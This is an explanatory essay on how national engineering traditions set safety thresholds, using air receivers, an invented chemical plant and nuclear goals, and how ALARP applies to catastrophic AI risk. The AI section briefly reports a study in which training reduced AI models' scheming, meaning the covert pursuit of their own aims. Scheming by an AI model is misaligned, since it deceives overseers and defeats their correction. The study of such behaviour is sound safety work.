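# How National Engineering Traditions Shape the Way AI Safety Is Argued

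## What a safety argument is and how governments ask for one

A safety argument is the reasoning and evidence offered to show that a system is safe enough to use. Governments require such arguments for boilers, aircraft, railways and chemical plants, and they are now working out what to require of companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Germany, Britain, the United States and Japan can all draw on long experience of deciding who must show that a dangerous machine is safe, to whom, and with what kind of proof. Their answers differ, and the differences are easiest to see in machines much simpler than an AI model.

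### One steel tank, four arguments

A workshop compressor stores pressurized air in a steel tank called an air receiver. If a seam fails, the tank can kill anyone standing next to it. Suppose the workshop's owner has to convince a stranger that this will not happen.

The owner could point to a code. In the United States, the federal regulation *Air receivers* (eCFR) requires every new air tank in a workplace to follow the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). According to ASME, volunteer experts write the code, which covers design, fabrication and inspection. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, tells its inspectors that most pressure vessels in American service follow either this code or one from the American Petroleum Institute. The federal rule also requires a drain at the tank's lowest point and a gauge in plain view, and it forbids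 any valve between the tank and its safety valve. The owner can then argue that experienced people worked out what keeps such tanks from bursting, and that this tank follows their instructions. That argument depends on the instructions still being good, and in July 2026 the rule still named the code's 1968 edition.

In Germany the owner would more likely produce a certificate. The German ordinance on industrial safety, as published by the accident insurer BG ETEM, makes the employer responsible for having a pressure installation inspected before its first use, normally by an approved outside body. The inspector checks that the technical documents exist and are plausible, that the installation is safe where it stands, and that its protective measures work. The certificate records these findings and the date of the next inspection, and it stays on site for as long as the installation is in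 use. For large steam boilers the employer also needs a permit from the authorities, who will expect a report from the inspection body confirming that the boiler can run safely.

In Britain, users of pressure systems must demonstrate that they know the safe operating limits and that the system is safe within them, according to *Written schemes of examination* (2012), a leaflet from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the country's workplace safety regulator. A safety case is a fuller, written version of that demonstration. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. (An "assurance case" has the same form but can be about any property, such as security.) British law requires safety cases for things like offshore oil platforms. Nobody writes one for a workshop compressor, but a compressor makes a simple example.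 Its tank could burst from over-pressure, corrosion or a bad weld. The owner could argue that a relief valve deals with over-pressure, citing last month's test, and that regular draining deals with corrosion, citing wall-thickness readings. An X-ray could support the claim that the weld is sound. A sceptic could challenge any part of this argument, including the claim that there are only three ways the tank could burst.

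The maker could also promise to pay for any harm the tank causes. OPSS's *Risk Lexicon* (2021), a glossary from Britain's Office for Product Safety and Standards, defines product liability as the liability of manufacturers, processors, distributors and sellers for harm, injury or damage. A promise to pay is an odd argument for safety because it includes nothing about the tank's steel. The buyer reasons instead that a company that has to pay for burst tanks has a motive to find out why they burst.

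### Hazard, risk and proof

Engineers have fairly fixed terms for what these arguments are about. *Safety aspects* (2014), which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish for people who draft standards, defines most of them. A hazard is a potential source of harm, in this case the compressed air. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how much people are exposed, how likely the hazardous event is, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm once it starts.

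Some invented figures show how these combine. Say a tank of this type bursts once in 100,000 years of service, somebody is within range a fifth of the time, and that person escapes unhurt half the time. The chance of an injury in any one year is then 1/100,000 × 1/5 × 1/2, or one in a million. Putting the compressor behind a wall changes only the second factor, while using thicker steel changes only the first.

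Residual risk is whatever remains after such measures. It never reaches zero, and the guide does not require it to. The guide advises against using "safe" as a label, and prefers "protective helmet" to "safety helmet". It defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and tolerable risk as the level accepted in a given context based on the current values of society. Every safety argument therefore contains a value judgement. Measuring the thickness of the tank's wall, for example, cannot settle how many injuries per million tank-years a society should tolerate.

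Two other features of these definitions matter more for new technology than for old. First, the guide describes "safe" as protection from *recognised* hazards, so a hazard nobody has thought of does not count against a claim of safety. This gap is small for steel tanks, because engineers have had a very long time to learn how they fail, but it may be most of the problem for a machine without that history. Second, the definitions differ on what counts as harm. ISO/IEC include only harm to people's health, property and the environment, while OPSS adds economic loss and psychological injury, so an argument that is complete under the narrower definition can leave out a good deal under the wider one.

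Evidence is anything a doubter can check, such as the steel mill's test report, an X-ray, the record of a pressure test, or ten years without a leak. The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. If nobody knows whether the weld is sound, the tank stays off when the owner has the burden, but keeps running when an inspector or an injured worker has to show that the weld is bad. The British duty to "demonstrate" puts the burden on the user, whereas an ordinary negligence suit puts it on the injured person. The German boiler permit divides it. The applicant must show on paper that the design meets the requirements, and the authority must then grant the permit.

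### Rules about means and rules about ends

People discussing how governments should word their demands usually distinguish between prescriptive and goal-based regulation, which is useful but too coarse. A prescriptive rule specifies the measure to take, such as fitting a particular valve. Goal-based regulation sets the required result and leaves the duty holder, the person or company legally responsible for controlling the risk, to choose how to achieve it and to prove that it has been achieved.

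A better classification comes from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the American government, in a 2018 report on high-hazard industries such as pipelines and offshore drilling. The report's chapter *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* sorts rules by whether they command an action (means) or a result (ends), and by whether they target one contributor to an accident (micro) or the whole problem (macro). The examples in this table come from the report.

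| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| **Micro** | Install a particular type of valve; build a pipeline from a specified grade of steel | Pass a test for shock resistance; show that everyone can leave a building in a set time |
| **Macro** | Analyse the risks; run a safety management programme and revise it at intervals | Keep the workplace free from recognised hazards; avoid a transport accident |

American car regulation illustrates the micro–macro difference. The federal agency addresses crashes through hundreds of separate standards for things such as lights, brakes and stability, each aimed at one factor in crashes. For fuel economy, the same agency sets an average for a manufacturer's whole fleet, and the manufacturer decides whether to meet it with lighter bodies or smaller engines.

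People use the label "performance-based", which is close in meaning to "goal-based", for two different cells of the table. Some apply it to the shock test and others to the safety management programme. But a rule that requires a management programme sets no level of performance. It requires the firm to carry out certain activities and does not allow substitutes. In the ordinary sense of the word, it is as prescriptive as a rule about valves, though it prescribes analysis and planning instead of hardware. Growing interest in this type of rule prompted the study, according to The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017).

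The National Academies accordingly list "goal-based" and "safety case" regulation under macro-means, but the British regime seems to belong in two cells at once. It requires an action, writing a safety case. But the case typically has to show that risks are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), roughly that any further cut would cost grossly more than it was worth, and that is a result, aimed at the whole problem. The American rule on air receivers also occupies two cells, on a smaller scale. The drain it requires at the lowest point is a means. The rule also sets a limit, since the safety valves must keep the pressure from rising more than 10 percent above the tank's permitted maximum, and the owner may use one valve or several to do it.

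Each cell has drawbacks. An inspector can easily verify a particular valve, but the firm must keep that valve even when a better one becomes available. A limit on results allows the firm to switch, provided someone can measure the result reliably and affordably. Management rules suit plants that the regulator does not understand in detail, but they need officials who can tell a good plan from a bad one and firms with the staff to write it. Liability comes closest to what the public cares about, but it is weak when a firm believes that the accident will not happen or would go bankrupt long before paying in full. For catastrophic harm, the committee thought that payment afterwards could be unacceptable as the only control.

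It is hard to say how much weight such points deserve. The report's closing chapter, the National Academies' *Summary Assessment*, found that claims about the merits of each type are too often anecdotal and that there is a lack of systematic research on what works where. Catastrophes are also rare, so it is hard to tell whether a given rule prevents them. The committee suggested tracking near misses instead, but warned that these may not correlate well with major accidents.

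People who write about AI now disagree over the same choice. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue for macro-means rules rather than "guardrails", by which they mean fixed rules and uniform tests. Cary Coglianese is a law professor whose earlier work was the basis for the committee's tables. Coglianese and Crum think AI is too varied, and changes too fast, for a regulator to know in advance which measure or test to require. For example, a ban on racial variables will not stop a model from discriminating if it can infer race from postal codes. They make an exception for narrow uses, such as an AI-assisted car brake, which can face the ordinary brake test. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argues similarly against certifying AI systems before release, because no test can cover a tool that did not exist when the system was certified.

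That last point is hard to answer, but it applies to more than tests. A safety case also covers a stated use in a stated setting, and a new tool can change both. A management system handles this better only if the people running it notice the new tool and an outsider can tell whether they did. The committee's worry about officials' expertise applies fully here.

### The five parts of a safety system

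Sorting commands by type leaves out who checks compliance, and the committee deliberately excluded non-binding guidance. These omissions remove much of what is distinctive about German inspection and Japanese official guidance, so comparing countries requires a broader framework. The National Academies describe a regulator as the body that creates the command, monitors compliance and imposes the consequences. Splitting the first two jobs gives five parts: a duty, a threshold, a form of argument, a checker and a sanction.

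The duty determines who must act. All three national rules on pressure equipment place it on the employer, user or owner, while product liability places it on the maker and sellers. The threshold sets how safe is safe enough, and it is not always stated. The American rule leaves it implicit in the code, so an owner whose tank matches the 1968 edition never has to say what chance of bursting is acceptable. The form of argument is what the duty holder must produce, whether a match with the code, a certificate or a written demonstration.

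Different systems use different checkers. Germany uses an outside body by default, but for some installations the ordinance accepts a qualified person instead and forbids the employer to give that person technical instructions. Britain also allows in-house checkers. Under HSE's guidance on the *Pressure Systems Safety Regulations 2000 (PSSR)*, they should be independent of the firm's operating side and have the authority to stop the equipment. In a lawsuit, a judge or jury does the checking after the accident. Sanctions range from refusing to let the machine start to fines and damages.

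A government can also set up some of these parts without the others. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 created the first American federal review framework for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Liu (2026), writing for the Federation of American Scientists, calls the framework an important shift even though it is voluntary. Companies have no duty to take part and face no legal penalty if they don't. The framework is therefore not regulation under the National Academies' definition, which covers only binding commands.

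### Four countries

The national traditions differ in which of the five parts they rely on most. "Tradition" here means institutions, laws and professional habits, not national character. It includes who trains the inspectors, what the law requires an owner to produce, and which document an engineer opens first. A German engineer who moves to Aberdeen to work on oil platforms will soon be writing safety cases, because the regulator there requires them. It is a separate question whether these traditions also explain how countries treat AI, or whether something simpler does, such as where the AI companies are based. None of the traditions is pure. The National Academies found that safety regimes often mix types of rule, and the four countries also mix types of checker and sanction.

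German law tends to state a general duty and leave the details to technical standards written by committees of engineers. Outside inspection bodies, the best known of which are the TÜV companies, then check the machines. But the ordinance that requires the inspector's certificate also requires employers to document their own risk assessment, which the authorities can demand to see.

British law puts a broad duty on whoever creates a risk and expects them to show how they have met it. In the most hazardous industries, they have to do this at length and in writing. The law also still requires some inspections. Under *The Pressure Systems Safety Regulations 2000*, nobody may run a pressure system without a written scheme for a competent person to examine it periodically.

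American agencies write detailed rules, often let manufacturers declare their own products compliant, and leave much of the rest to the courts. The Occupational Safety and Health Act also imposes a very general duty on employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm.

Japanese ministries rely heavily on official guidance, much of which is not binding, and on practice that officials and companies work out together. However, the law requires boiler inspections.

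## How safe is safe enough: four national tests applied to one plant

Every safety system needs a point at which the duty holder may stop adding safeguards. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) describes three ways of choosing it. A regulator can cap the risk that anyone has to bear, compare the cost of a safeguard with the harm it would prevent, or demand state-of-the-art controls whatever the circumstances. HSE combines all three. Other countries do too, but weight them differently, so a plant that passes one country's test can fail another's.

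An invented chemical plant has 100 neighbours and adds 3 in 100,000 to each neighbour's chance of dying in any one year. For £2 million, the owner could install a safeguard that halves this risk for 20 years. Without it, the plant kills an expected 100 × 3/100,000 = 0.003 neighbours a year. The safeguard would prevent half of those deaths, or 0.03 over its lifetime. Does the owner have to buy it?

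The British test covers work hazards in general, the German number comes from railways, and the American and Japanese numbers come from nuclear power. A Japanese or American chemical inspector would not apply a reactor goal to this plant. The exercise shows how the tests work, but it is a poor guide to how strictly each country treats its chemical industry.

### Britain: gross disproportion

The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal had already defined that phrase in 1949, in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a case about a miner who died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes the key passage, which requires the owner to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. The owner may leave a measure out only by showing "a gross disproportion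 between them", with the risk insignificant next to the sacrifice. The owner must therefore still adopt a safeguard that costs somewhat more than it is worth.

The courts have never said how much more counts as gross, and HSE has no formula for it either. Its nuclear inspectors start from figures that HSE gave to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. For workers, costs may reach three times the benefits before the disproportion is gross. For the public the factor is 2 where the risk is low and 10 where it is high. Inspectors of major chemical hazards use similar rules of thumb. As a rough formula, the owner must fit the safeguard if

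cost ≤ factor × value of a life × expected deaths prevented.

HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, puts the cost of a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. About three quarters of this is the monetary value placed on the lost life itself, and the rest covers such things as lost output. Preventing 0.03 deaths is worth about £68,000, so even at the highest factor, 10, the owner would have to spend only £680,000. The safeguard costs £2 million, or 29 times the benefit, so ALARP does not require it. Discounting at HSE's effective rate of 1.5 percent a year for health and safety benefits slightly weakens the case for the safeguard, because it reduces the £68,000 to roughly £58,000.

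This answer depends on how many people live beside the plant and how much the owner would save. If there were 300 neighbours instead of 100, ten times the benefit would just exceed the £2 million cost, and the owner might have to pay. According to HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, which covers major hazard sites, inspectors look at the net sacrifice, which is the cost minus gains such as lower plant replacement costs. Suppose the accident that threatens the neighbours happens once in 1,000 years and would also wreck the plant, which would cost £150 million to rebuild. Halving the accident's frequency for 20 years would save the owner an expected £1.5 million. The net cost would fall to £500,000, which is about seven times the benefit to the original 100 neighbours and within the tenfold limit.

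HSE also puts the calculation second to authoritative good practice, which it expects the owner to follow regardless of any risk estimate. Sources of good practice include official guidance and technical standards. If good practice calls for a guard on a machine, the owner must keep it on however briefly the machine runs. HSE adds that cost-benefit analysis cannot be the sole argument in an ALARP decision, and that nobody may use it to undermine existing standards. So if good practice at comparable plants already includes the £2 million safeguard, the owner cannot use the £68,000 figure to avoid buying it.

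HSE combines this test with its well-known numerical limits. These go back to a recommendation by Sir Frank Layfield, who ran the Sizewell inquiry, and HSE published the first version of the framework in February 1988. Under the current version, a yearly risk of death is unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 for workers, and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public exposed to it in society's wider interest. Below 1 in a million, the risk is "broadly acceptable" for both groups, though the legal duty to take reasonably practicable measures still applies. Between these levels, the risk is tolerable if the owner keeps it ALARP. The invented plant's risk of 3 in 100,000 is about a third of the public limit.

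HSE says the limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the death rate in British construction was about 1 in 21,000, far below the ceiling for workers. Public concern can also override a low risk estimate. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for adventure activities, although the historic risk of death was low.

HSE has a separate criterion for accidents that could kill many people at once. It regards an accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Even if every accident at the invented plant killed all 100 neighbours, such an accident would happen only about once in 33,000 years, so the plant passes this test too. Although the plant may stay beside existing houses, HSE would advise against building the same houses there now. It advises planners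 against significant housing developments where the individual risk of death is above 10 in a million a year, and the risk here is 30 in a million. The reason for the difference is again cost, since refusing planning permission is much cheaper than rebuilding a factory.

### Germany: proven practice and a railway number

A German official would begin with the safeguard's track record. The state of the art (*Stand der Technik*), the middle of three grades of technical strictness in German law, requires the owner to follow the best proven technical practice. Under this test, the owner will normally need the safeguard if operators of similar plants have shown that it works, but does not need it if it exists only as a promising prototype, even a cheap one.

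Germany also considers cost, but at a different stage. The Federal Immission Control Act, the main German law on industrial plants and pollution, requires the effort of possible measures to be proportionate to their benefit when officials determine the state of the art for a type of plant. Most of the weighing therefore happens once for the whole class, whereas Britain makes the comparison for each plant, where the number of neighbours can decide the outcome. An order to upgrade an existing German plant must also be proportionate, so the owner can object to the cost, but there is no official value of a life for settling the dispute.

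HSE objects to using this approach alone because it can ignore the balance of costs and benefits. Taken literally, it would require furniture factories to be as clean as factories that produce medicines. Assessing plants by type answers most of this objection, because nobody would class the two kinds of factory together. It doesn't help much with a plant that is the only one of its type.

German chemical law sets no general numerical limit on a neighbour's risk. A number has to come from the railways, where engineers use a criterion called minimum endogenous mortality, or MEM. The European railway standard EN 50126 describes it alongside ALARP and a French rule that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. MEM begins with the lowest death rate of any age group, that of children between 5 and 15, taken as 2 in 10,000 a year. A person may be exposed to many technical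 systems at once, so each may add only a twentieth of that rate, or 1 in 100,000 a year.

The invented plant's risk is three times this limit. The safeguard would reduce it to 1.5 in 100,000, which is still too high. The plant therefore clearly fails the MEM test, but the test does not settle whether the owner should buy the safeguard, since the safeguard alone cannot bring the risk below the limit.

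### The United States and Japan: nuclear goals

American law requires nuclear plants to give the public "adequate protection", and Congress let the regulator decide what that means. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 increased the pressure for a numerical safety goal. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces how the agency arrived at one.

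The first full proposal, from the NRC's advisory committee in 1980, looks surprisingly British. It gave each risk an upper limit and a lower goal, and it required plants to keep reducing their risks until the cost passed a set amount: $1 million for each delayed cancer death averted and $5 million for each early death, with extra weight for rare accidents that kill many people at once. In 1983 the NRC adopted a simpler cost test for a trial period, mainly for plants that missed one of the numerical goals. It set the amount at $1,000 per person-rem, a unit of radiation dose summed over a population. The advisory committee meanwhile worried that cost-benefit analysis would become a major factor, perhaps the main one, in safety decisions. The final 1986 policy omitted the cost test.

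Two numerical objectives remained. For an average person living within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of the cancer risk from all other causes. Analysts usually put the American accident death rate at about 5 in 10,000 a year. The first objective is therefore about 5 in 10 million a year, and the invented plant's risk is 60 times that.

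The objective applies to the average risk among people living within the mile. If 6,000 people lived there and the accident could reach only 100 of them, the average would drop to 5 in 10 million and the plant would just meet the objective, although those 100 would be in as much danger as before.

American radiation rules also contain a duty similar to ALARP, to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", but it may not last. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) reported in July that the NRC's proposed new rule would remove this duty while keeping the scientific model behind radiation limits. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) listed 17 February 2027 as the date for the final rule. If the rule takes effect as proposed, operators already below the dose limits will lose one reason to look for cheap further reductions.

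In 2003 Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission drafted a goal that the average risk of death from a nuclear accident should not exceed about 1 in a million a year, both for prompt deaths near the site and for cancer deaths further away. The invented plant's risk is 30 times that limit. The commission never formally adopted the draft, and the Fukushima accident of 2011 exposed a weakness in any goal that counts only deaths. Well over 100,000 people had to leave their homes, but radiation killed very few of them, if any. In 2013 the new Nuclear Regulation Authority therefore added a goal for contamination. Accidents that release more than 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137, roughly a hundredth of the Fukushima release, should happen no more than once in a million years of reactor operation, excluding those caused by terrorist attacks. This goal can't be applied to the invented plant, because it is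 a chemical plant and contains no caesium.

The American committee had seen the same gap in 1980. It discussed the loss of farmland and aquifers as a possible measure of harm but proposed no goal for it.

| Test | Made for | Yearly risk to one person | The plant today | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British limit for the public | Work hazards | 1 in 10,000 | Within the limit | Within the limit |
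| Minimum endogenous mortality | Railways | 1 in 100,000 | 3 times over | 1.5 times over |
| Japanese draft goal, 2003 | Nuclear power | About 1 in a million | 30 times over | 15 times over |
| American goal for prompt death, 1986 | Nuclear power | About 5 in 10 million | 60 times over | 30 times over |

The strictest figure (American) and the loosest (British) differ by a factor of 200, but they serve different purposes, so the ratio does not show how much more careful one country is than the other. The British figure is the highest risk HSE will tolerate, and owners are supposed to get far below it. The American figure is an aspiration. A plant that misses it has broken no rule, because the NRC does not treat the goals as a substitute for its regulations or as the sole basis for a licensing decision. During the trial of the 1983 goals, the NRC told its staff to keep licensing plants solely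 by whether they met the existing regulations.

In ordinary cases, good practice in Britain, the state of the art in Germany, and a large body of detailed rules in American nuclear licensing usually determine the outcome, rather than the number. All three are records of what engineers have already found to work, so for a familiar plant they may well lead to much the same safeguards. The differences between the tests matter most where there is no such record.

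### ALARP and catastrophic AI risk

Advanced AI has very little of that record, and some of its developers think it could kill everyone. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, apply British safety engineering to this problem. They observe that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity side of the risk assessment would appear infinite. In their view, ALARP eases this difficulty. Under ALARP, a developer may decide that the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and deploy the system anyway.

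ALARP works only if someone can put numbers into its formula. If the loss is infinite, any reduction in its probability, however small, is infinitely valuable. No cost is then grossly disproportionate, so the developer has to adopt every safeguard anyone can think of, including not building the model. This amounts to a ban, though nobody has argued for a ban on its merits.

A finite loss avoids this result but creates another problem. Eight billion deaths at HSE's value come to about £18 quadrillion, though HSE worked out that value for workplace accidents and there is little reason to think it scales up to the whole human race. A safeguard that cuts the chance of such a catastrophe by one in a million is then worth £18 billion, while one that cuts it by one in a trillion is worth £18,000. No test or accident record can currently show which figure is closer to the truth, so the decision depends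 almost entirely on a guess. HSE's usual remedy is to vary the doubtful inputs and see whether the answer holds. Its guidance says that the more robust the results, the more suitable the analysis is for ALARP decisions, which makes this analysis close to useless by HSE's own standard.

The numerical limits are no better suited to the job, because most of them describe the risk to one person. A machine with a 1 in 20,000 chance each year of killing everybody on Earth would be within the British limit for individual members of the public. HSE's criterion for accidents that kill 50 people accounts for scale, but extending it proportionally to eight billion deaths gives a limit of about 1 in 800 billion a year, which nobody could verify. HSE warns that the criterion may not hold even for a burst dam. American AI bills contain casualty figures that define which disasters count, but they set no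 acceptable frequency for those disasters.

HSE's framework does allow exceptions to the arithmetic. HSE accepts that society regards some risks as unacceptable because the consequences are too extreme, however small the likelihood, and that a regulator facing serious uncertainty may need to focus more on consequences than on likelihood. British regulators have banned a few things outright, such as the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that is very hard to contain. But such a ban is a political judgement about what to permit, and someone has to make it before ALARP can be applied.

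The best defence of ALARP is that it makes the owner keep looking for ways to reduce risk. Suppose the owner of the chemical plant has turned down the £2 million safeguard, and an engineer then suggests an £80,000 gas detector that would cut the risk by a third. Over 20 years it would prevent 0.02 deaths, a benefit worth about £45,000. The cost is less than twice the benefit, so the owner has to fit the detector even at the lowest of HSE's factors for the public. MEM sets a fixed limit, so an owner whose plant has just met it has no reason under MEM to consider the detector.

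This part of ALARP carries over to AI fairly well, because a developer can often tell that one measure is better than another without knowing the chance of catastrophe. Feakins and colleagues say that a safety case would require the developer to document every action taken on the risk that remains. They give the example of a model that has learned information relevant to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons from its training data. The developer cannot remove all of it, so it trains the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. Because that method is imperfect, the developer also trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. A named person then has to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. Feakins and colleagues also cite a result from OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research, in which this second kind of training cut scheming, roughly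 a model's covert pursuit of its own aims, from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. This result is a good reason to use the method, even though it does not show how likely a disaster is with or without it.

The developer still needs a way to decide when to stop searching. For a chemical plant, the cost comparison eventually provides a stopping point, which inspectors can check against other plants. An AI developer that wants to stop early only has to write down a very small probability, although the rule in *Edwards* would also require it to show where that probability came from.

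## Germany: from a general legal clause to a standard and a certificate

German law seldom lets owners decide alone when they have added enough safeguards. A statute sets a general requirement, a private committee writes a standard for meeting it, and an outside inspector issues a certificate. Inspection is the oldest of the three and began before there were any common standards to inspect against.

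### The boiler inspectors

On 28 January 1865 a steam boiler exploded in a Mannheim brewery, killing the attendant and badly injuring four other men. Meile der Innovationen's *Technical Supervisory Association 1866*, a local history page, attributes the explosion to a crack that an inspection could have found. Prussian officials had inspected boilers regularly since 1856, but nobody did so in the Grand Duchy of Baden, which included Mannheim. In January 1866, 22 Baden businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure their own boilers.

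Germany's best-known safety institution, the TÜV, is based partly on an English idea, the technical inspection association. According to TÜV Nord's *A brief history of the steam engine*, the first such association in the world was the Manchester Steam Users Association.

Few boiler owners joined the association until 1868, when the Baden trade ministry called on all of them to do so. The association could then hire its first engineer, Carl Isambert. He found wedged safety valves, design faults and owners who did not know how to run their boilers. On his second tour he found far fewer defects, and a year later he reported that none of the boilers he had inspected was in acute danger of exploding. Isambert was assessing his own work, but other cities set up similar associations, and Germany had twenty within ten years.

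At first the engineers decided for themselves what made a boiler sound. Binding principles for testing materials came only in 1881, and guidelines for calculating boiler shells in 1884. Around 1900 the German states began handing inspection duties to the associations, which saved the states money and kept officials out of the factories. The Mannheim association became a Technischer Überwachungsverein (technical inspection association), or TÜV, in 1938. Today's TÜV companies compete for customers, and the business that needs a certificate usually pays for it.

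### The contract with DIN

Most German standards come from the German Institute for Standardization (DIN), a private association that grew out of an industry committee founded in 1917. DIN has 68 standards committees, which draw on more than 40,000 outside experts. No law or contract made DIN the national standards body until the federal government did so in a contract dated 5 June 1975, which is still in force.

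Germany's contract with the Deutsches Institut für Normung (DIN) recognises DIN as the body responsible for German standards and as the country's representative in international standards organisations. In return, DIN must take account of the public interest and write standards that lawmakers can use to describe technical requirements, according to *Vertrag zwischen der Bundesrepublik Deutschland und dem Deutschen Institut für Normung* (2020), by the Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages). The federal government (Bundesregierung) counted about 8,000 standards and specifications cited in German legal provisions in its policy paper *Normungspolitisches Konzept* (2009).

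DIN gained no sovereign powers. The government can ask for a standard in the public interest and set a deadline after consulting DIN. If DIN misses the deadline, the government may write its own rule, and DIN must then change or withdraw any standard that contradicts it. As far as the research service could tell in 2020, the government had never used this procedure. It can also influence DIN through the seats ministries hold on its governing board and some of its committees.

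### Three levels of strictness

A German statute on a technical hazard typically contains a general clause that names one of three levels.

| Level | What the authority or court has to establish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted rules of technology | What most practitioners in the field regard as correct | Energy Industry Act |
| State of the art | What advanced practice can do, even if most of the field has not adopted it | Federal Immission Control Act |
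| State of science and technology | What current scientific knowledge shows to be necessary | Atomic Energy Act |

The Energy Industry Act links such a clause to a private standard. It requires electrical installations to follow the generally accepted rules of technology, and presumes that an installation does so if it meets the rules of the VDE, the German association of electrical engineers. An owner may depart from the VDE rules, but must then show by other means that the installation is safe enough.

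The leading judgment on the three levels concerned a nuclear reactor. In December 1972 the authorities granted the first partial permit for a fast breeder, which produces plutonium as it runs, at Kalkar on the lower Rhine. A farmer who owned land within a mile of the site sued. The administrative court that heard the appeal thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for such a dangerous technology, and it referred the question to Germany's highest court, the Federal Constitutional Court. That court upheld the statute in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978).

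They reasoned that safety requirements have to be kept up to date and that parliament is badly placed to do it. An open term such as "state of the art" passes the job to the authorities and, if someone sues, to the courts. The first level, the generally accepted rules, is easy to establish because a court need only find the majority opinion among practitioners, but these rules lag behind new technology. The second level, the state of the art, avoids much of that lag, but officials find it harder to establish the relevant facts. Under the third and strictest level, the authority must refuse the licence if science shows that a precaution is necessary and nobody can yet build it.

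The court also addressed residual risk, since no one could completely rule out an accident at Kalkar. It held that the Atomic Energy Act still allows a licence, provided the probability of an accident is as low as possible. The more serious the possible harm, the lower that probability must be, though the court gave no figure. The court said the remaining uncertainty comes from the limits of human knowledge and that citizens have to live with it.

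This leaves much to whoever decides that a risk is small enough. The legal scholar Jens Kersten argues in *A Farewell to Residual Risk?* (2012) that the decision is ultimately a matter of political responsibility. Germany's reaction to the Fukushima accident supports his view. In 2011, a government ethics commission found that the accident had changed people's perception of the risks of nuclear power, but not the risks themselves. Parliament nevertheless closed eight reactors that summer and set closing dates for the rest. The Kalkar judgment, which concerned a breeder reactor that never went into operation, had already provided for such a reversal by holding that new developments may oblige parliament to re-examine its original decision.

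### The New Approach

Before 1985 the European Community tried to harmonise product rules by writing technical details into directives, which member states had to adopt unanimously, and some took many years. The Council's resolution of 7 May 1985 on a "new approach" limited directives to essential requirements, such as a vessel's ability to withstand its working pressure, and left the details to European standards bodies. Germany had worked in a similar way since its 1968 law on technical equipment, and the Community had already tried the method on electrical goods in 1973.

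The European Commission asks the standards bodies for a standard that adds detail to a law, and national bodies such as DIN send experts to the committees that write it. Once the Commission publishes a reference to the finished text in the EU's Official Journal, the text is a harmonised standard. Authorities must then presume that a product that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements it covers, which is known as the presumption of conformity. They can rebut the presumption with evidence that the product is dangerous. The standard remains voluntary, but a maker that doesn't follow it has to prove conformity without the presumption.

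The first New Approach directive, in 1987, covered simple pressure vessels, such as the air receivers found in workshops. Under its current version, a maker of all but the smallest vessels must have an outside body examine the design. Following the harmonised standards is optional, but a maker that has followed them can choose to have only the documents examined. Otherwise it must also submit a prototype.

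The outside body is called a notified body because a member state has notified the Commission that it is competent. Several TÜV companies are notified bodies. European law requires a notified body only for riskier products. Makers of most ordinary machines assess conformity themselves, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark, so the European system relies heavily on self-certification.

### Safety integrity levels

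Standards for pressure vessels can specify wall thickness, but a computer that shuts down a chemical reactor has no comparable dimension to specify. German committees addressed this problem in two preliminary standards around 1990. DIN V 19250 sorted protective equipment into eight classes by the severity and probability of the harm. DIN V VDE 0801 covered computers in safety roles. Both influenced IEC 61508, the international standard on the safety of electrical and electronic control systems, whose first edition appeared between 1998 and 2000. HSE's 1987 guidelines on programmable systems also influenced the standard.

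IEC 61508 assigns each safety function a safety integrity level, or SIL, from 1 to 4. For a function that acts only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, SIL 1 means it fails between once in every 10 and once in every 100 times it is needed. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so a SIL 4 function fails between once in every 10,000 and once in every 100,000 times.

In a hypothetical example, the pressure control on a gas tank fails once in 10 years. A relief valve then prevents a burst 99 times out of 100, and a worker is close enough to be killed a fifth of the time. The yearly chance of a death is 1/10 × 1/100 × 1/5, or 1 in 5,000. The company's target is 1 in a million, which it must take from another source because IEC 61508 does not set one. To meet that target, it must cut the risk by a factor of 200. An automatic shutdown that fails at most once in every 200 times it is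 needed would be enough, and this falls within SIL 2.

The company must then show that its equipment meets the target. Suppose the shutdown develops a hidden fault once in 100 years on average and engineers test it every year. A fault stays hidden for about six months on average, so the shutdown is out of action 1/100 × 1/2 = 1/200 of the time, which just meets the target. If the engineers tested it every two years, the same equipment would be out of action 1/100 of the time, twice what the target allows.

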